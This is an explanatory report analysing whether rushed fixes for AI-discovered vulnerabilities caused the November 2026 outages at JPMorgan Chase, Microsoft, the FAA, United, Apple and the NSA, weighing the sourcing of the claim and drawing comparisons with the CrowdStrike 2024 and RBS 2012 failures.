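Stein attributed the story to three unnamed people "familiar with the private conversations." Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026), a post on a technology discussion site, reproduces several of his paragraphs. Stanciuc summarized the story for the technology outlet The Next Web. She wrote that banks and agencies had run AI models on their own systems and felt pressure to close the gaps quickly because they knew attackers had similar tools. The fixes, she wrote, then temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

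A congressional official who had been briefed told Stein, "They're trying to push through a lot of patches all at once." The official added that this was more than the system was designed for.

"The system" could mean the computers. Installing hundreds of patches uses processing power and forces machines to restart, so a data center might run short of working machines. But the official could also have meant the procedure for approving and testing changes, which is more likely to let a bad patch through when requests arrive faster than staff can read them. Forlini (2026) quotes Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance on this second problem in *'A failure of implementation'*, a Fortune article. He said staff are under pressure to apply large numbers of fixes "that can break things" and don't always have time to test each one fully. Chase's "software bug" fits this reading more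 easily, though restarting many machines could also trigger an old bug.

The explanation passed through several people before Stein published it. Engineers presumably told an executive what had gone wrong, the executive told a member of Congress or an aide, and someone who knew of that conversation told Stein. Technical detail tends to get lost in retelling. Someone may have said "we were installing security updates when it failed", which a listener could easily have turned into "the security updates made it fail".

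The explanation also came early. Chase's trouble began on Monday and Stein's story appeared on Tuesday, so any conversation about Chase took place within about a day and a half of the first complaints. Engineers can sometimes identify a bad change in minutes, especially if undoing it fixes the problem, but they usually need much longer to fully work out why it failed and why testing missed it.

People who describe closed conversations often stay anonymous to keep their access. Three sources are better than one, but their agreement adds little if all three sat in on the same call or heard about it from the same colleague. The story is fairly good evidence that somebody gave Congress this explanation, weaker evidence that the explanation was right, and still weaker evidence that it was right about every outage that week.

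The reported speakers also had reasons to prefer this account. A bank executive who says "we broke it while protecting our customers" will probably be judged less harshly than one who says "we made a mistake". The NSA, which advises others on security, would rather attribute an outage to its own diligence than leave people wondering about an intrusion. These motives don't make the account false, and an executive who misleads members of Congress takes a risk, since they can call the bank back to explain itself.

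### Whether the claim covers Chase

In the paragraphs of Stein's story that Slashdot reproduces, JPMorgan Chase appears only as an example of a bank that had publicly blamed software bugs. The claim that patches were the cause concerns "this week's widespread tech outages" as a group. No account of the story identifies JPMorgan as a bank that briefed Congress, or reports that its executives blamed a patch for their outage.

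Slashdot describes the speakers as "Bank CEOs" in its headline but as "Wall Street executives" in the text beneath it, a term that could include a bank's head of technology or a senior lobbyist. These accounts also do not identify the members of Congress who heard the explanation.

The link to Chase is therefore a reasonable inference. Chase was the only large bank that had confirmed an outage of its own that week, so if a Wall Street executive was explaining a failure at his or her own bank, Chase is the obvious candidate. But an executive from another bank could have been repeating industry talk about Chase, or describing smaller faults at their own bank that never made the news.

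Bank executives and the NSA can find out what changed on their own systems, but neither ran Microsoft's email service or the air traffic control system, which had failed the week before. Their explanation therefore deserves much more weight for their own systems than for the whole week's failures.

### What AI did in this account

Stein reported that AI models found the flaws, people hurried to fix them, and the fixes caused the trouble. He did not report that an AI model had attacked a bank or shut anything down.

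Some headlines blurred this. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI That Caused the Massive Outages* (Tangermann, 2026) gives the correct order of events, but someone who read only the headline would think that AI had done the damage itself. The phrase "AI-driven patches" in Slashdot's headline could mean either patches that AI made necessary, which is what Stein described, or patches that AI wrote. A commenter under the Slashdot post suspected that AI-generated patches were the larger problem, but offered no evidence.

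Banks do use AI to write code, so the suspicion has some basis. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, described a related danger to Forlini. A model can find a flaw within seconds without identifying what else a fix will break, and the person approving the patch sees the recommendation but not the systems it affects. Shah was talking about such tools in general, and no one Forlini quotes claims to know how Chase prepared its changes.

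If AI only finds the flaws, the bank needs more time or more people to test the fixes, but if AI also writes the fixes, the bank has to ask whether its reviewers understand the code they are approving.

Slashdot also carries a reaction from Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode, who found the explanation reassuring in one sense because it meant there had been no attack. But he expected updates to old systems to be rocky and thought that more advanced models would keep finding new flaws. Steinhauer was more hopeful. He expects the number of discoveries to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying problems, and he compared the outages to closing a bridge to mend a crack. The Chase outage does little to settle their disagreement about how long the disruption will last.

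### Which newsrooms confirmed it

Several outlets carried the story within a day, but most were repeating Stein's reporting. Stanciuc wrote that The Next Web had not independently verified it. Tangermann credits the Washington Sun and adds no source of his own. *Inside the secret briefings*, a Daily Mail article (Ibbetson, 2026), attributes its account of the conversations to the Sun's three sources.

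Stanciuc also cites separate reporting by Robert McMillan of the Wall Street Journal, who found that most of the affected companies and agencies had blamed system upgrades that went wrong. This supports part of the Sun's account, since installing a security patch is a kind of upgrade, but the upgrades McMillan described were not necessarily security patches.

Forlini, reporting for a different newsroom, came closest to getting confirmation. A spokesperson for the team of Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told her that the botched implementation of such patches was linked to the NSA's outage and to the "banking outages".

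"Linked to" is weaker than "caused by", and the spokesperson named no bank. Forlini lists Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase as having had outages that week, although only Chase had confirmed one. If the spokesperson was right about any bank, it was most likely Chase, but that is again an inference from which bank had confirmed an outage.

The spokesperson may also have drawn on the same conversations as Stein's sources. Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA, so the agency would probably have briefed him, and his office is a good source on what the NSA said. The committee has no similar authority over banks, and Forlini does not report how the office learned about the banks.

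Senator Warner's own statement was more cautious. *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026) was on his website by 5:35 p.m. Eastern time on November 17, apparently before the Sun's story appeared, so he was probably not repeating Stein. Warner called his assessment preliminary, according to *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. He said AI was exposing vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed, and organizations were under pressure to install fixes quickly, sometimes simultaneously, on systems not designed for such rapid change. He said the evidence so far pointed toward "legitimate efforts to secure our systems". IANS noted that he identified no affected system, gave no technical findings and established no common cause.

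His wording is very close to that of the congressional official in Stein's story, who also spoke of many patches at once and of systems not designed for them. The two may have heard the same briefing. If so, the Sun's story, Warner's statement and his spokesperson's comment to Fortune could all come from a single conversation.

This explanation was also useful to Warner. Walsh (2026), in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI...*, reported for the Virginia public broadcaster WHRO that Warner, the committee's incoming chairman, wants legislation requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities. Such a law is easier to argue for after a week in which flaws found by AI appear to have stopped bank payments. But telling the public something that the NSA knew to be wrong would hurt a senator about to lead the committee.

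Security executives' comments that week make the patching explanation more plausible but contain no facts about Chase. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote on X that "some of the recent outages" were the result of a "deluge of patches", according to Forlini. His company sees many customers' networks, so he may have had particular cases in mind, but Forlini doesn't quote him naming any. His company also sells products to organizations with this problem.

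### Do the official explanations contradict it?

The fact-checking site Crosscheck rated the Sun's central claim misleading in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), saying it contradicts official explanations from JPMorgan, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control.

JPMorgan's public statements don't conflict with what Congress was reportedly told. A faulty patch is a software bug, and the bank most likely meant that it had not been attacked when it denied the problem was cyber-related.

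The NSA's public statement is in tension with the Sun's story but doesn't rule it out. The agency said on November 17 that "scheduled routine maintenance" had caused a "temporary degradation" of some of its networks. IANS adds that the agency's mission-critical capabilities kept working. Scheduled maintenance normally includes installing patches, so the public and private explanations could describe the same night's work. "Routine" does seem at odds with "rushed", but maintenance scheduled months ahead can still include far more patches than usual, because planners add whatever has become urgent.

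The objection is stronger for the FAA. Neither the banks nor the NSA ran the FAA's systems, and the Sun's story includes no statement from the FAA. If the FAA's failure had nothing to do with security fixes, the claim about the whole week's outages is too broad. That would be a good reason to doubt the general theory, but it wouldn't settle what happened at Chase.

Crosscheck's rating also combines the question of whether bankers and the NSA gave Congress this explanation with the question of whether it is correct. The public statements are mainly evidence about the second question. They can't rule out a private conversation, and people sometimes give legislators a longer explanation than they give the press.

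Crosscheck's other two verdicts were better supported. It rated as unproven the claims that fast patching of AI-found flaws is a new systemic risk that caused the wave of outages, and that officials had been more candid in private than in public. When Crosscheck wrote on November 18, nobody had published technical evidence for the first claim. For the second, the only accounts of what officials had said in private came from Stein's unnamed sources.

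### Brian Moynihan's remark

A week after the Sun's story, Bank of America CEO Brian Moynihan gave a similar explanation under his own name. Betz (2026) reported for Fox Business on November 24, in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, that Moynihan had attributed recent glitches at banks to real-time AI cybersecurity patching and assured customers that their money was safe.

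The outlet's headline and summary paraphrase Moynihan, so their exact wording is weak evidence of what he meant. The headline's phrase "real-time AI cyber upgrades" could mean upgrades against flaws that AI had found or upgrades that an AI system performed. The first is much more likely, given his earlier remarks about AI.

"Real-time" is also ambiguous. It may mean that banks fix flaws as soon as they learn of them, or that they change systems while customers are using them instead of waiting for a night or a weekend, as they normally would. Chase's trouble began around midday on a Monday, which would fit equally well with a change made during working hours or a weekend change whose faulty code ran smoothly until Monday's traffic arrived.

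Neither the headline nor the summary names Chase. A reader in late November would have taken "recent banking tech outages" to include the largest one, eight days earlier, and Moynihan must have known that. But he runs a competitor, so his staff would have seen payments to and from Chase slow down, but not which program had failed inside Chase or what its engineers had changed. He could have heard more from other bankers, though nothing in the Fox Business summary indicates that he did.

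He may instead have been talking mainly about his own bank. It had reported no fault of its own on November 16, but he may have had other glitches in mind. If so, his remark is evidence that hurried patching can disrupt a large bank, but not that it disrupted Chase.

He was well placed to know whether the patching caused outages, because he was chief executive of a bank with 4,000 people working on it. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to help fix flaws that Mythos and other AI models had identified, according to Tech Times UK's *Bank of America Hires 1,000 Extra Staff* (2026). Forlini, citing CNBC, reports that they joined 3,000 of the bank's own staff.

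Moynihan had raised the concern four months before the Chase outage, when he had no failure to explain. In a July interview, Bloomberg's *BofA’s Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* (2026), he called Mythos "a big change in the amount of work" and spoke of how fast banks would have to deal with their vulnerabilities.

By November, Moynihan did have something to gain from the patching explanation. Customers worried about their money would find it more comforting than theft, and it justified the cost of 1,000 contractors. But he was also admitting that banks' own work was interrupting customers' service, which is awkward when regulators expect banks to test changes first. That makes his remark more credible than a boast about security would be. It isn't clearly independent of the Sun's story, though, because he could have read it or even been one of the Wall Street executives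 it described.

### Jamie Dimon's complaint

Dimon had much better access to the facts about Chase, but his most widely repeated remark from this period was about paying AI companies for protection against AI-powered threats. He compared it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", the Financial Times reported on December 6. Wisevoter's *JPMorgan's Dimon Likens AI Protection to Arsonist's Extinguisher* (2026), which relied partly on a summary by the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that he made the remark at an event in November, soon after the outage.

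Dimon was complaining about who profits from AI security and did not say what failed at Chase, although the timing of his remark suggests a connection. He could have made the same complaint if the outage had never happened. Executives at two other major banks, which had no outage to explain, told the newspaper anonymously that they shared his resentment. A bank chief executive said the bank now used cheaper models for almost everything except fixing the security weaknesses that the leading AI companies had exposed.

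Much of the rest of the coverage is about replacing encryption, which is a separate job from patching. Banks have to adopt methods that a future quantum computer could not break, and regulators have given them until 2035, or 2031 for the most important systems. Boston Consulting Group estimates that a hurried change would cost the industry $25 billion, against about $12 billion for an orderly one. The estimate suggests that haste is expensive in general, but it has no bearing on the November 16 outage.

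JPMorgan buys AI services, so Dimon may hope that complaining publicly about the price will lower it or persuade governments to make AI companies bear more of the cost. His bank also had early access to Mythos, so it had benefited from the product as well as paid for its consequences. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended his company by pointing to steps he called "pro-safety and commercially costly", such as delaying its latest model.

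Dimon's December 5 remark about a mistaken software upgrade is far more relevant to the outage. According to the headline of CFi.CN's report, he also warned that a hurried defense against AI threats would lead to ten times as many mistakes. Together, the two statements come close to the explanation that Congress had reportedly heard, and by then Dimon had had almost three weeks to learn what his engineers had found. But the warning in the headline is about the future, and the headline doesn't identify the November upgrade as one of those hurried defenses. Dimon could have been using the outage as an example of what rushed security work does, or of how easily even an ordinary upgrade goes wrong.

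## Other outages of the same week and their stated causes

The executives and the NSA were reportedly explaining a week of failures that included Chase's. Between Thursday, November 12 and Wednesday, November 18, Microsoft, the FAA, United Airlines, Apple and the NSA all had trouble with important systems. If hurried security patches caused the week's outages, there should be evidence of them in these cases too. Microsoft and the FAA have explained their failures in some detail, and neither explanation involves a hurried security patch. The NSA's outage is the closest match to the account Congress reportedly heard.

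### Microsoft's email outage

On November 12, many customers of Microsoft 365, a package of office software, lost access to their email. The outage lasted from 11:20 a.m. Eastern time until 11:10 the next morning, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The chat program Teams, file storage and the AI assistant Copilot also had problems.

Microsoft at first described a technical issue during an upgrade. Veiga still gave that explanation on November 16, although Microsoft had by then sent customers a preliminary report with a different one. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces the failure to an update that Microsoft installed in July on its gateway servers, which connections pass through on their way to the email service.

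The update contained a bug that did no harm for more than three months. Under heavy load, it made a server's processor cores wait for one another until the machine ran out of processing power and memory. The problem is worse on machines with many cores, but Microsoft had run most of its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores.

About 15 hours before the November outage, Teams traffic moved automatically onto the same gateway, adding to its load. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes this move as routine. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. When American offices reached their busiest hours, servers began to freeze. Traffic from the frozen servers moved to healthy ones, which then froze too, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Engineers couldn't quickly undo the July change with their usual tools because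 it was months old, so they had to write a new update that restored the earlier code.

In its final *Post Incident Report* of November 20, Microsoft (2026) still blamed a dormant defect. It had earlier attributed the reduced capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but now attributed it to planned maintenance. Patching may have been part of that maintenance. But Microsoft wrote that the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the midday peak were together within normal limits and would not have caused a disruption without the defect.

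By Microsoft's account, the outage was not caused by the more than 1,000 security fixes it had released two days earlier, on November 10, despite the suspicious timing. The defect came from the July update, which was not one of the patches being rushed out that week. ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) reports that the defect came from a fix for the gateway servers, so the update was a patch in the broad sense. It may have fixed a vulnerability, but Constantin doesn't describe it as a security patch.

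### The nationwide ground stop

On Friday, November 13, the FAA ordered a ground stop, barring all US flights from taking off. It lasted more than four hours, disrupted thousands of flights and was the longest since the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026).

The FAA was replacing old copper wire with fiber-optic cable at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. A new router there set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed an older part of the agency's network. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House panel on December 1 that the cause was a bad installation on a flawed fiber line. He said he was surprised that one device at a remote site could do so much damage.

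The contractor, L3Harris, instead blames incompatible routers, according to KSL's *FAA leader to face Congress*. The disagreement matters for deciding who was at fault, but both explanations involve network equipment, not a security patch. Both also fit what Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the day after the ground stop, when he pointed to L3Harris's work on old technology at a remote location, as Berger and Rose (2026) reported in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*.

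At the hearing, Bedford also backed a $50 billion overhaul of air traffic control, so he had some reason to stress the age of the equipment. But a botched installation is embarrassing to admit while asking for money. Congress approved $12.5 billion for the overhaul in 2025, months before Anthropic showed Mythos to anyone outside the company, so the project predates the alarm over AI-found flaws.

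Crosscheck was therefore right to object that the FAA's explanation conflicts with the Washington Sun's story, at least if the story referred to every outage that week.

### United and Apple

United's outage occurred on the same Monday as Chase's. It lasted more than 90 minutes and delayed departing flights, according to ABC News' *1.5-hour-long system outage forces United Airlines to delay departing flights* (2026). Ryan (2026), in *United Airlines System Outage Delays Flights Nationwide*, reported that the outage affected communications with pilots and the calculation of aircraft weight. A plane cannot take off until the airline has its weight figures, which would explain the delayed departures.

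ABC News' *United Airlines briefly has 'systemwide' disruption to departing flights* (2026) reported that United saw no indication of a "cybersecurity-related issue". The phrase is as ambiguous as Chase's "cyber-related", and probably also meant an attack. It doesn't indicate what did go wrong, so United's outage is not evidence for or against the patching explanation.

Apple's App Store and its payment service, Apple Pay, also went down. The date was most likely November 17 or 18, because the Apple outage is missing from Futurism's November 17 list of the month's failures but appears in a list from the next day in Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026). Apple said that "an internal update caused some outages this morning", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

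An internal update could be a security patch, a new feature or a change of settings. Apple, like Chase, belonged to Project Glasswing, so it was probably fixing flaws found by AI that autumn, but that doesn't show what was in the update.

### The NSA's classified network

NSA Net, which National Security Agency staff use to share classified information, began working only intermittently on Tuesday, November 17. The agency told employees at its Maryland headquarters to arrive at staggered times so that tens of thousands of people would not log in at once. By evening it had closed the headquarters to most of them, and the disruption continued on Wednesday.

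The NSA had mentioned only routine maintenance, but Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on Tuesday that the maintenance affected PHP, a common programming language. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source familiar with the situation who said Clayton was right. Matishak adds that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found "the vulnerability", which implies that the maintenance was meant to fix one.

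A security patch therefore probably caused the NSA's outage, which fits what Senator Warner's spokesperson told Fortune. That would also explain why the NSA reportedly gave Congress this account of the week, since the agency would have been describing what had just happened on its own network.

Another person told Matishak (2026), in *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, that the network had been unstable for weeks, which fits the reported explanation less neatly. A long run of patches could explain the instability, but so could an overloaded old network that was going to fail anyway. If a person found the flaw being patched, the patch would not support the part of the reported explanation that concerns AI.

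### Sorting the causes

| Outage | Date (November 2026) | What stopped | Stated cause | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–13 | Email, parts of Teams and other services | Bug from a July fix, exposed by heavy load and reduced capacity | Other planned change |
| FAA | 13 | All US departures | Bad router installation during a move from copper to fiber | Other planned change |
| United | 16 | Pilot communications, weight calculations | None | Unknown |
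| Apple | 17 or 18 | App Store, Apple Pay | "Internal update" | Other planned change, contents unknown |
| NSA | From 17 | Classified internal network | Maintenance affecting PHP | Probably a security patch |

Microsoft's outage is the hardest to classify. A planned change introduced the bug in July, but the November failure was mostly due to load. Anyone counting only changes made that week would have to put it in its own category. Apple's could move to the security column if the company ever describes its update. The FAA's case seems settled.

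### What officials said in public

That week, three members of the Trump administration publicly denied a cyberattack but gave different explanations for what had happened.

Clayton told the House Homeland Security Committee on November 18 that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". The Washington Sun had published its story the day before, but he did not endorse the patching explanation for the whole week. His broader description fits the evidence better because it covers a router and a July update as well as a patch. Later in his testimony, he came close to the reported explanation when he said that faster computing and more capable software were making legacy systems age more quickly.

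He also saw no indication that the outages were related, according to Reuters. This doesn't necessarily contradict the briefings, because he was mainly responding to the fear that one attacker had caused all the outages, and separate faults can still result from the same rush to patch.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio's public remarks came closest to the briefings. He told reporters in Manila that companies' patches were at times "creating short-term disruption in the way the system works", but also said that the outages were "distinct, and they're different in their causation", according to ABC News. The two remarks are compatible because "at times" leaves room for some of the outages to have had other causes. Rubio did not say which outages he attributed to patches, and a secretary of state is not an obvious source on Chase's computer systems.

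Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin changed his explanation within a day or so. According to *The NSA’s Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information* (Tangermann, 2026), he told Fox News on Monday that he had "talked to one guy in the tech industry" who blamed AI, on the grounds that existing software was not "designed to work as fast" as AI. This explanation concerns speed, does not mention patches, and relies on one unnamed person.

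On Tuesday, Mullin told reporters instead that organizations were putting "new technology" on top of "really old computer systems" and overwhelming them. He said he was 98 percent certain that there had been no cyberattack. This explanation fits the FAA's failure almost exactly but fits Microsoft's poorly, because the bug there did the most damage on newer machines.

None of these statements publicly confirms that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI caused the week's outages. Like the briefings, they indicate that organizations mostly broke their own systems while changing them. Microsoft and the FAA also said AI had nothing to do with their failures. Microsoft's denial, as Veiga reported it, was about AI agents taking some action, so it would not rule out a flaw that AI had found.

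### Doubts about a common cause

Outside experts were divided, though less sharply than the headlines suggested. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that the detection of flaws had improved dramatically but that fixing them had not sped up to match. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, joked in an essay that Silicon Valley might now be moving fast to fix things and breaking them by accident. The mechanism they described is plausible, but neither offered evidence from inside any of the organizations that had outages, at least in the remarks ABC News quoted.

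Vasant Dhar, another professor at New York University, thought there was too little information to reach a conclusion. He told ABC News that, as far as he was concerned, no one had "fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages. He complained of getting information in "dribs and drabs".

Dhar was too harsh on Microsoft, which had published its final report four days before ABC News ran his remarks. Bedford's testimony a week later also supplied much of the FAA's account. Dhar's complaint is justified for United, Apple and Chase.

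The pattern could also have an ordinary explanation. Companies change their systems constantly, and those changes often cause outages, so we should expect to find a change behind most of the failures in a bad week even if nothing unusual was happening. To show that flaws found by AI explain the pattern, one would have to compare the number of outages caused by security patches that autumn with the number a year earlier. Neither the officials nor the experts quoted that week gave such a figure.

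Publicity may also have made the cluster look bigger. A 90-minute problem at one airline might have received little attention in a quiet month. After the outages at Microsoft and the FAA, reporters were looking for more failures, and readers were ready to connect them.

### What this means for Chase

The Chase outage is very unlikely to have a direct technical link to the two best-explained failures. The FAA's failure began with a router on its own network. Microsoft wrote that its defect was specific to a configuration for its email service and was not in the standard version of Windows, so Chase could not have had the same bug from running Windows on its own machines.

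The other cases make it more likely that Chase's outage started with a change. Four of the five organizations traced their failures to changes they had made or were making, and Dimon's reported remark about a mistaken software upgrade puts Chase in the same group. The cases are weaker evidence that the change was a security patch, because only one of the four changes was probably a security patch and newsworthy failures are a poor sample of what was happening inside banks. Moynihan's remarks about banking are better evidence on that point than the failures at an airline or in Arkansas.

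So a patch at Chase is more plausible than it would have been in an ordinary month, when banks had fewer to install, but the week's other outages don't show that there was one. If Chase's bug lay dormant for months, as Microsoft's did, the upgrade that Dimon mentioned could date from the summer, and checking only what the bank installed that weekend would miss it.

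## How a security patch can cause an outage: CrowdStrike in 2024 and RBS in 2012

Chase has not published a technical account of its outage, but detailed findings exist for two earlier failures that also began with a change to software. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. In June 2012, a failed upgrade at Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) disrupted banking for millions of customers, in some cases for weeks.

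Neither case exactly matches what Congress reportedly heard about hurried security patches. CrowdStrike's security update was not a fix for a flaw, and RBS's upgrade contained a patch that the regulators did not describe as a security fix. Both cases still show how a routine change gets past testing and how several explanations of one outage can all be accurate.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that checks a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it, the sensor, runs in the Windows kernel, where it can monitor almost everything the computer does. An error in an ordinary app usually crashes only that app, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

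The company updates the sensor in two ways. It releases new versions of the program, which it tests at length and sends out in stages. It also sends small files that list suspicious behavior for the program to look for, so the company can respond to a new kind of attack without changing the program.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a sensor version released in February 2024. That version added a check for attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The check's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

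The mismatch did no harm at first because the early files had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's fixed set of 12 automated test cases also used a file with a wildcard there, so they missed the mismatch too. A separate stress test found nothing wrong.

CrowdStrike released the first of these files on March 5 and three more in April, according to its *Executive Summary* (2024). All four worked as expected.

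On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a file that made the sensor compare the 21st value in a list with a specific criterion. A checking program had approved the file because it was written to expect 21 values from the sensor, but the sensor supplied only 20. The sensor read just past the end of the list and tried to use what was there as a memory address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed. Checking the length of the list first would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added that check six days later.

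CrowdStrike released the file at 12:09 a.m. Eastern time and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*, reported Microsoft's estimate that the file affected 8.5 million machines. Many banks were affected, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CrowdStrike releases initial findings about cause of IT outage* (2024).

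Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so many of these machines crashed again when they restarted, and at first staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of sensors were back online by July 29.

CrowdStrike had not released these files in stages. Customers could run an older version of the sensor, but they could not hold back the files in the same way. If the company had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 computers might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases the files in stages and lets customers decide when to install them.

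On the day of the CrowdStrike outage, chief executive George Kurtz blamed a defect in an update and wrote, "This was not a cyberattack." A security update had triggered a software bug that crashed the machines, and nobody had attacked the company. Chase's explanation and the one Congress reportedly heard could both be true in the same way. However, Kurtz did not deny that the outage was "cyber-related", which would have been hard for a cybersecurity company to do.

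The CrowdStrike case is weaker evidence about haste, because the company described the update as part of its regular operations, not as an emergency. But it had designed these files to be released quickly, and it gave them fewer safeguards than it gave new versions of the program.

According to CrowdStrike, the root cause was a mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs that had existed since February, and the July file only exposed it.

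### Royal Bank of Scotland, June 2012

The RBS failure is closer to Chase's in one respect, because it started in a bank's own central systems. The RBS group also owned NatWest and Ulster Bank. Two UK regulators investigated together, and the *Final Notice* (2014) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what happened day by day.

Banks generally update accounts in the evening with the day's deposits, withdrawals and payments. A program called a batch scheduler queues these updates as jobs and runs them in the right order. Balances are final only when the last job has finished.

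On Sunday, June 17, 2012, the group's technology staff upgraded the scheduler for NatWest and Ulster Bank from Version 1 to Version 2A because the old version no longer had adequate support. The "A" meant that this copy of Version 2 included a patch.

During the first full run, on Monday evening, the mainframe (the large central computer that processed the accounts) used more of its capacity than normal and slowed down, and several batches failed. Experts re-ran them by hand and completed the night's work.

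On Tuesday, the staff went back to Version 1. They had successfully tested going back from Version 2, but not from Version 2A, which the patch had made incompatible with Version 1. Their tests had also used unrepresentative data. After the switch back, a large number of jobs never appeared in the queue, and unprocessed work began to pile up.

Staff then loaded the missing jobs by hand. By Wednesday morning they had nearly finished NatWest's work from the night before, but not Ulster Bank's. By Thursday, Ulster Bank was more than a day behind. One day's processing started before the previous day's had ended, and the two interfered with each other. Processing at RBS and NatWest was stable by June 25, but Ulster Bank's scheduler did not fully recover until July 10.

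The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers in the UK, equal to 10% of the population. Most ATMs worked but showed out-of-date balances, so some people could not withdraw money that should have been in their accounts. Online banking log-ins failed intermittently. The banks applied the wrong interest, duplicated entries on statements and processed standing orders late. Some customers abroad had their cards declined and could not get cash, and some companies could not pay their staff. People who banked elsewhere also went without money they expected from the group's customers.

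The banks had to correct 7 million accounts, including some in the Republic of Ireland. They paid UK customers about £70.3 million in redress, or roughly £11 for each of the 6.5 million, and another £460,000 to people and firms that were not their customers.

The FCA fined the banks £42 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks, fined them another £14 million (PRA, 2014). The banks settled early, which reduced both fines by 30% from a total of £80 million. RBS accepted the UK findings in full and noted that Ireland's central bank had separately fined Ulster Bank's Irish business €3.5 million (RBS, 2014).

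The group's internal auditors came close to finding the weakness two years earlier, in August 2010, when they finished a review that covered the procedure for backing out changes to the scheduler. They could not fully test the controls because staff had kept too few records of earlier back-outs, but they did not mention this in their final report. The FCA said lack of money did not cause the failure. The group spent more than £1 billion a year maintaining its systems, and its mainframe technology was less than five years old.

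The published explanations of the cause differ, but all are accurate. The FCA called the incompatibility between the two versions the "actual cause". It used "underlying cause" for the untested back-out in one passage and for weak risk controls in another. The PRA's announcement mentioned only the weak controls. RBS blamed "a software upgrade failure" and did not mention the patch in that sentence. If a spokesman had blamed a software bug on the first morning, that would have been accurate too.

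Jamie Dimon's reported remark about a mistaken upgrade at Chase also leaves open whether a patch was involved. RBS used similar words to describe a failure in which a patch played a decisive part.

RBS's customers first noticed serious trouble three days after the upgrade, and the group then spent weeks clearing the backlog. Chase restored normal processing the same evening, so its staff either avoided a backlog on that scale or cleared it quickly. RBS later reduced the risk that one failure would spread by setting up separate schedulers for its banks. It had four by March 2014, and they ran twice as fast as before, according to RBS (2014).

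### How patching can overload a system

The congressional official who spoke to the Washington Sun complained of too many patches at once. Even bug-free patches can cause an outage if installing them takes too many machines out of service. The following example is invented and does not use Chase's numbers.

A bank has ten servers, each of which can handle 100 transactions a second, and customers send 800 a second. Staff take three servers out of service to patch and restart them. The remaining seven can handle only 700 a second, so 100 transactions join a queue every second. After an hour, 360,000 are waiting.

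Once all ten servers return, the bank can handle 1,000 transactions a second again. New transactions use 800 of those, which leaves 200 a second for the queue. Clearing the 360,000 queued transactions at that rate takes 1,800 seconds, or 30 minutes.

The queue forms only because a third server is out of service. With two out, the bank could still handle exactly 800 transactions a second, enough to keep up with demand. If demand fell to 200 a second at night, staff could patch seven servers at once and still have spare capacity.

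Customers usually make the problem worse by trying again. If retries raised demand from 800 to 900 a second, the queue would grow twice as fast and reach 720,000 after an hour. If customers kept retrying after the servers returned, the bank could clear only 100 a second from the queue, which would take two hours.

Overload alone is a poor explanation for the Chase outage. The outage lasted at least six and a half hours, and engineers could shorten one like the invented case by stopping the patching and returning the servers to service. It also began at midday, whereas banks normally restart important machines at night or on weekends. The length of the outage is easier to explain if some machines failed to restart properly, but then they probably had another problem, quite possibly a bug.

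### Emergency patches and testing

CrowdStrike and RBS both missed a serious problem in testing, even though neither was rushing to fix a newly discovered vulnerability. Companies with less time would presumably miss more, as several security and technology executives argued in the days after the Chase outage.

Yuval Itzchakov, who had told Reuters that emergency patches often skip the full testing cycle, said the pace and scale of these changes were themselves a source of failure. Jeff Collins, chief executive of the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds vulnerabilities "at machine speed" while testing and deployment safeguards remain "stuck at human speed". He thought worry about a theoretical break-in was making companies rush. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance put more weight on the danger of waiting.

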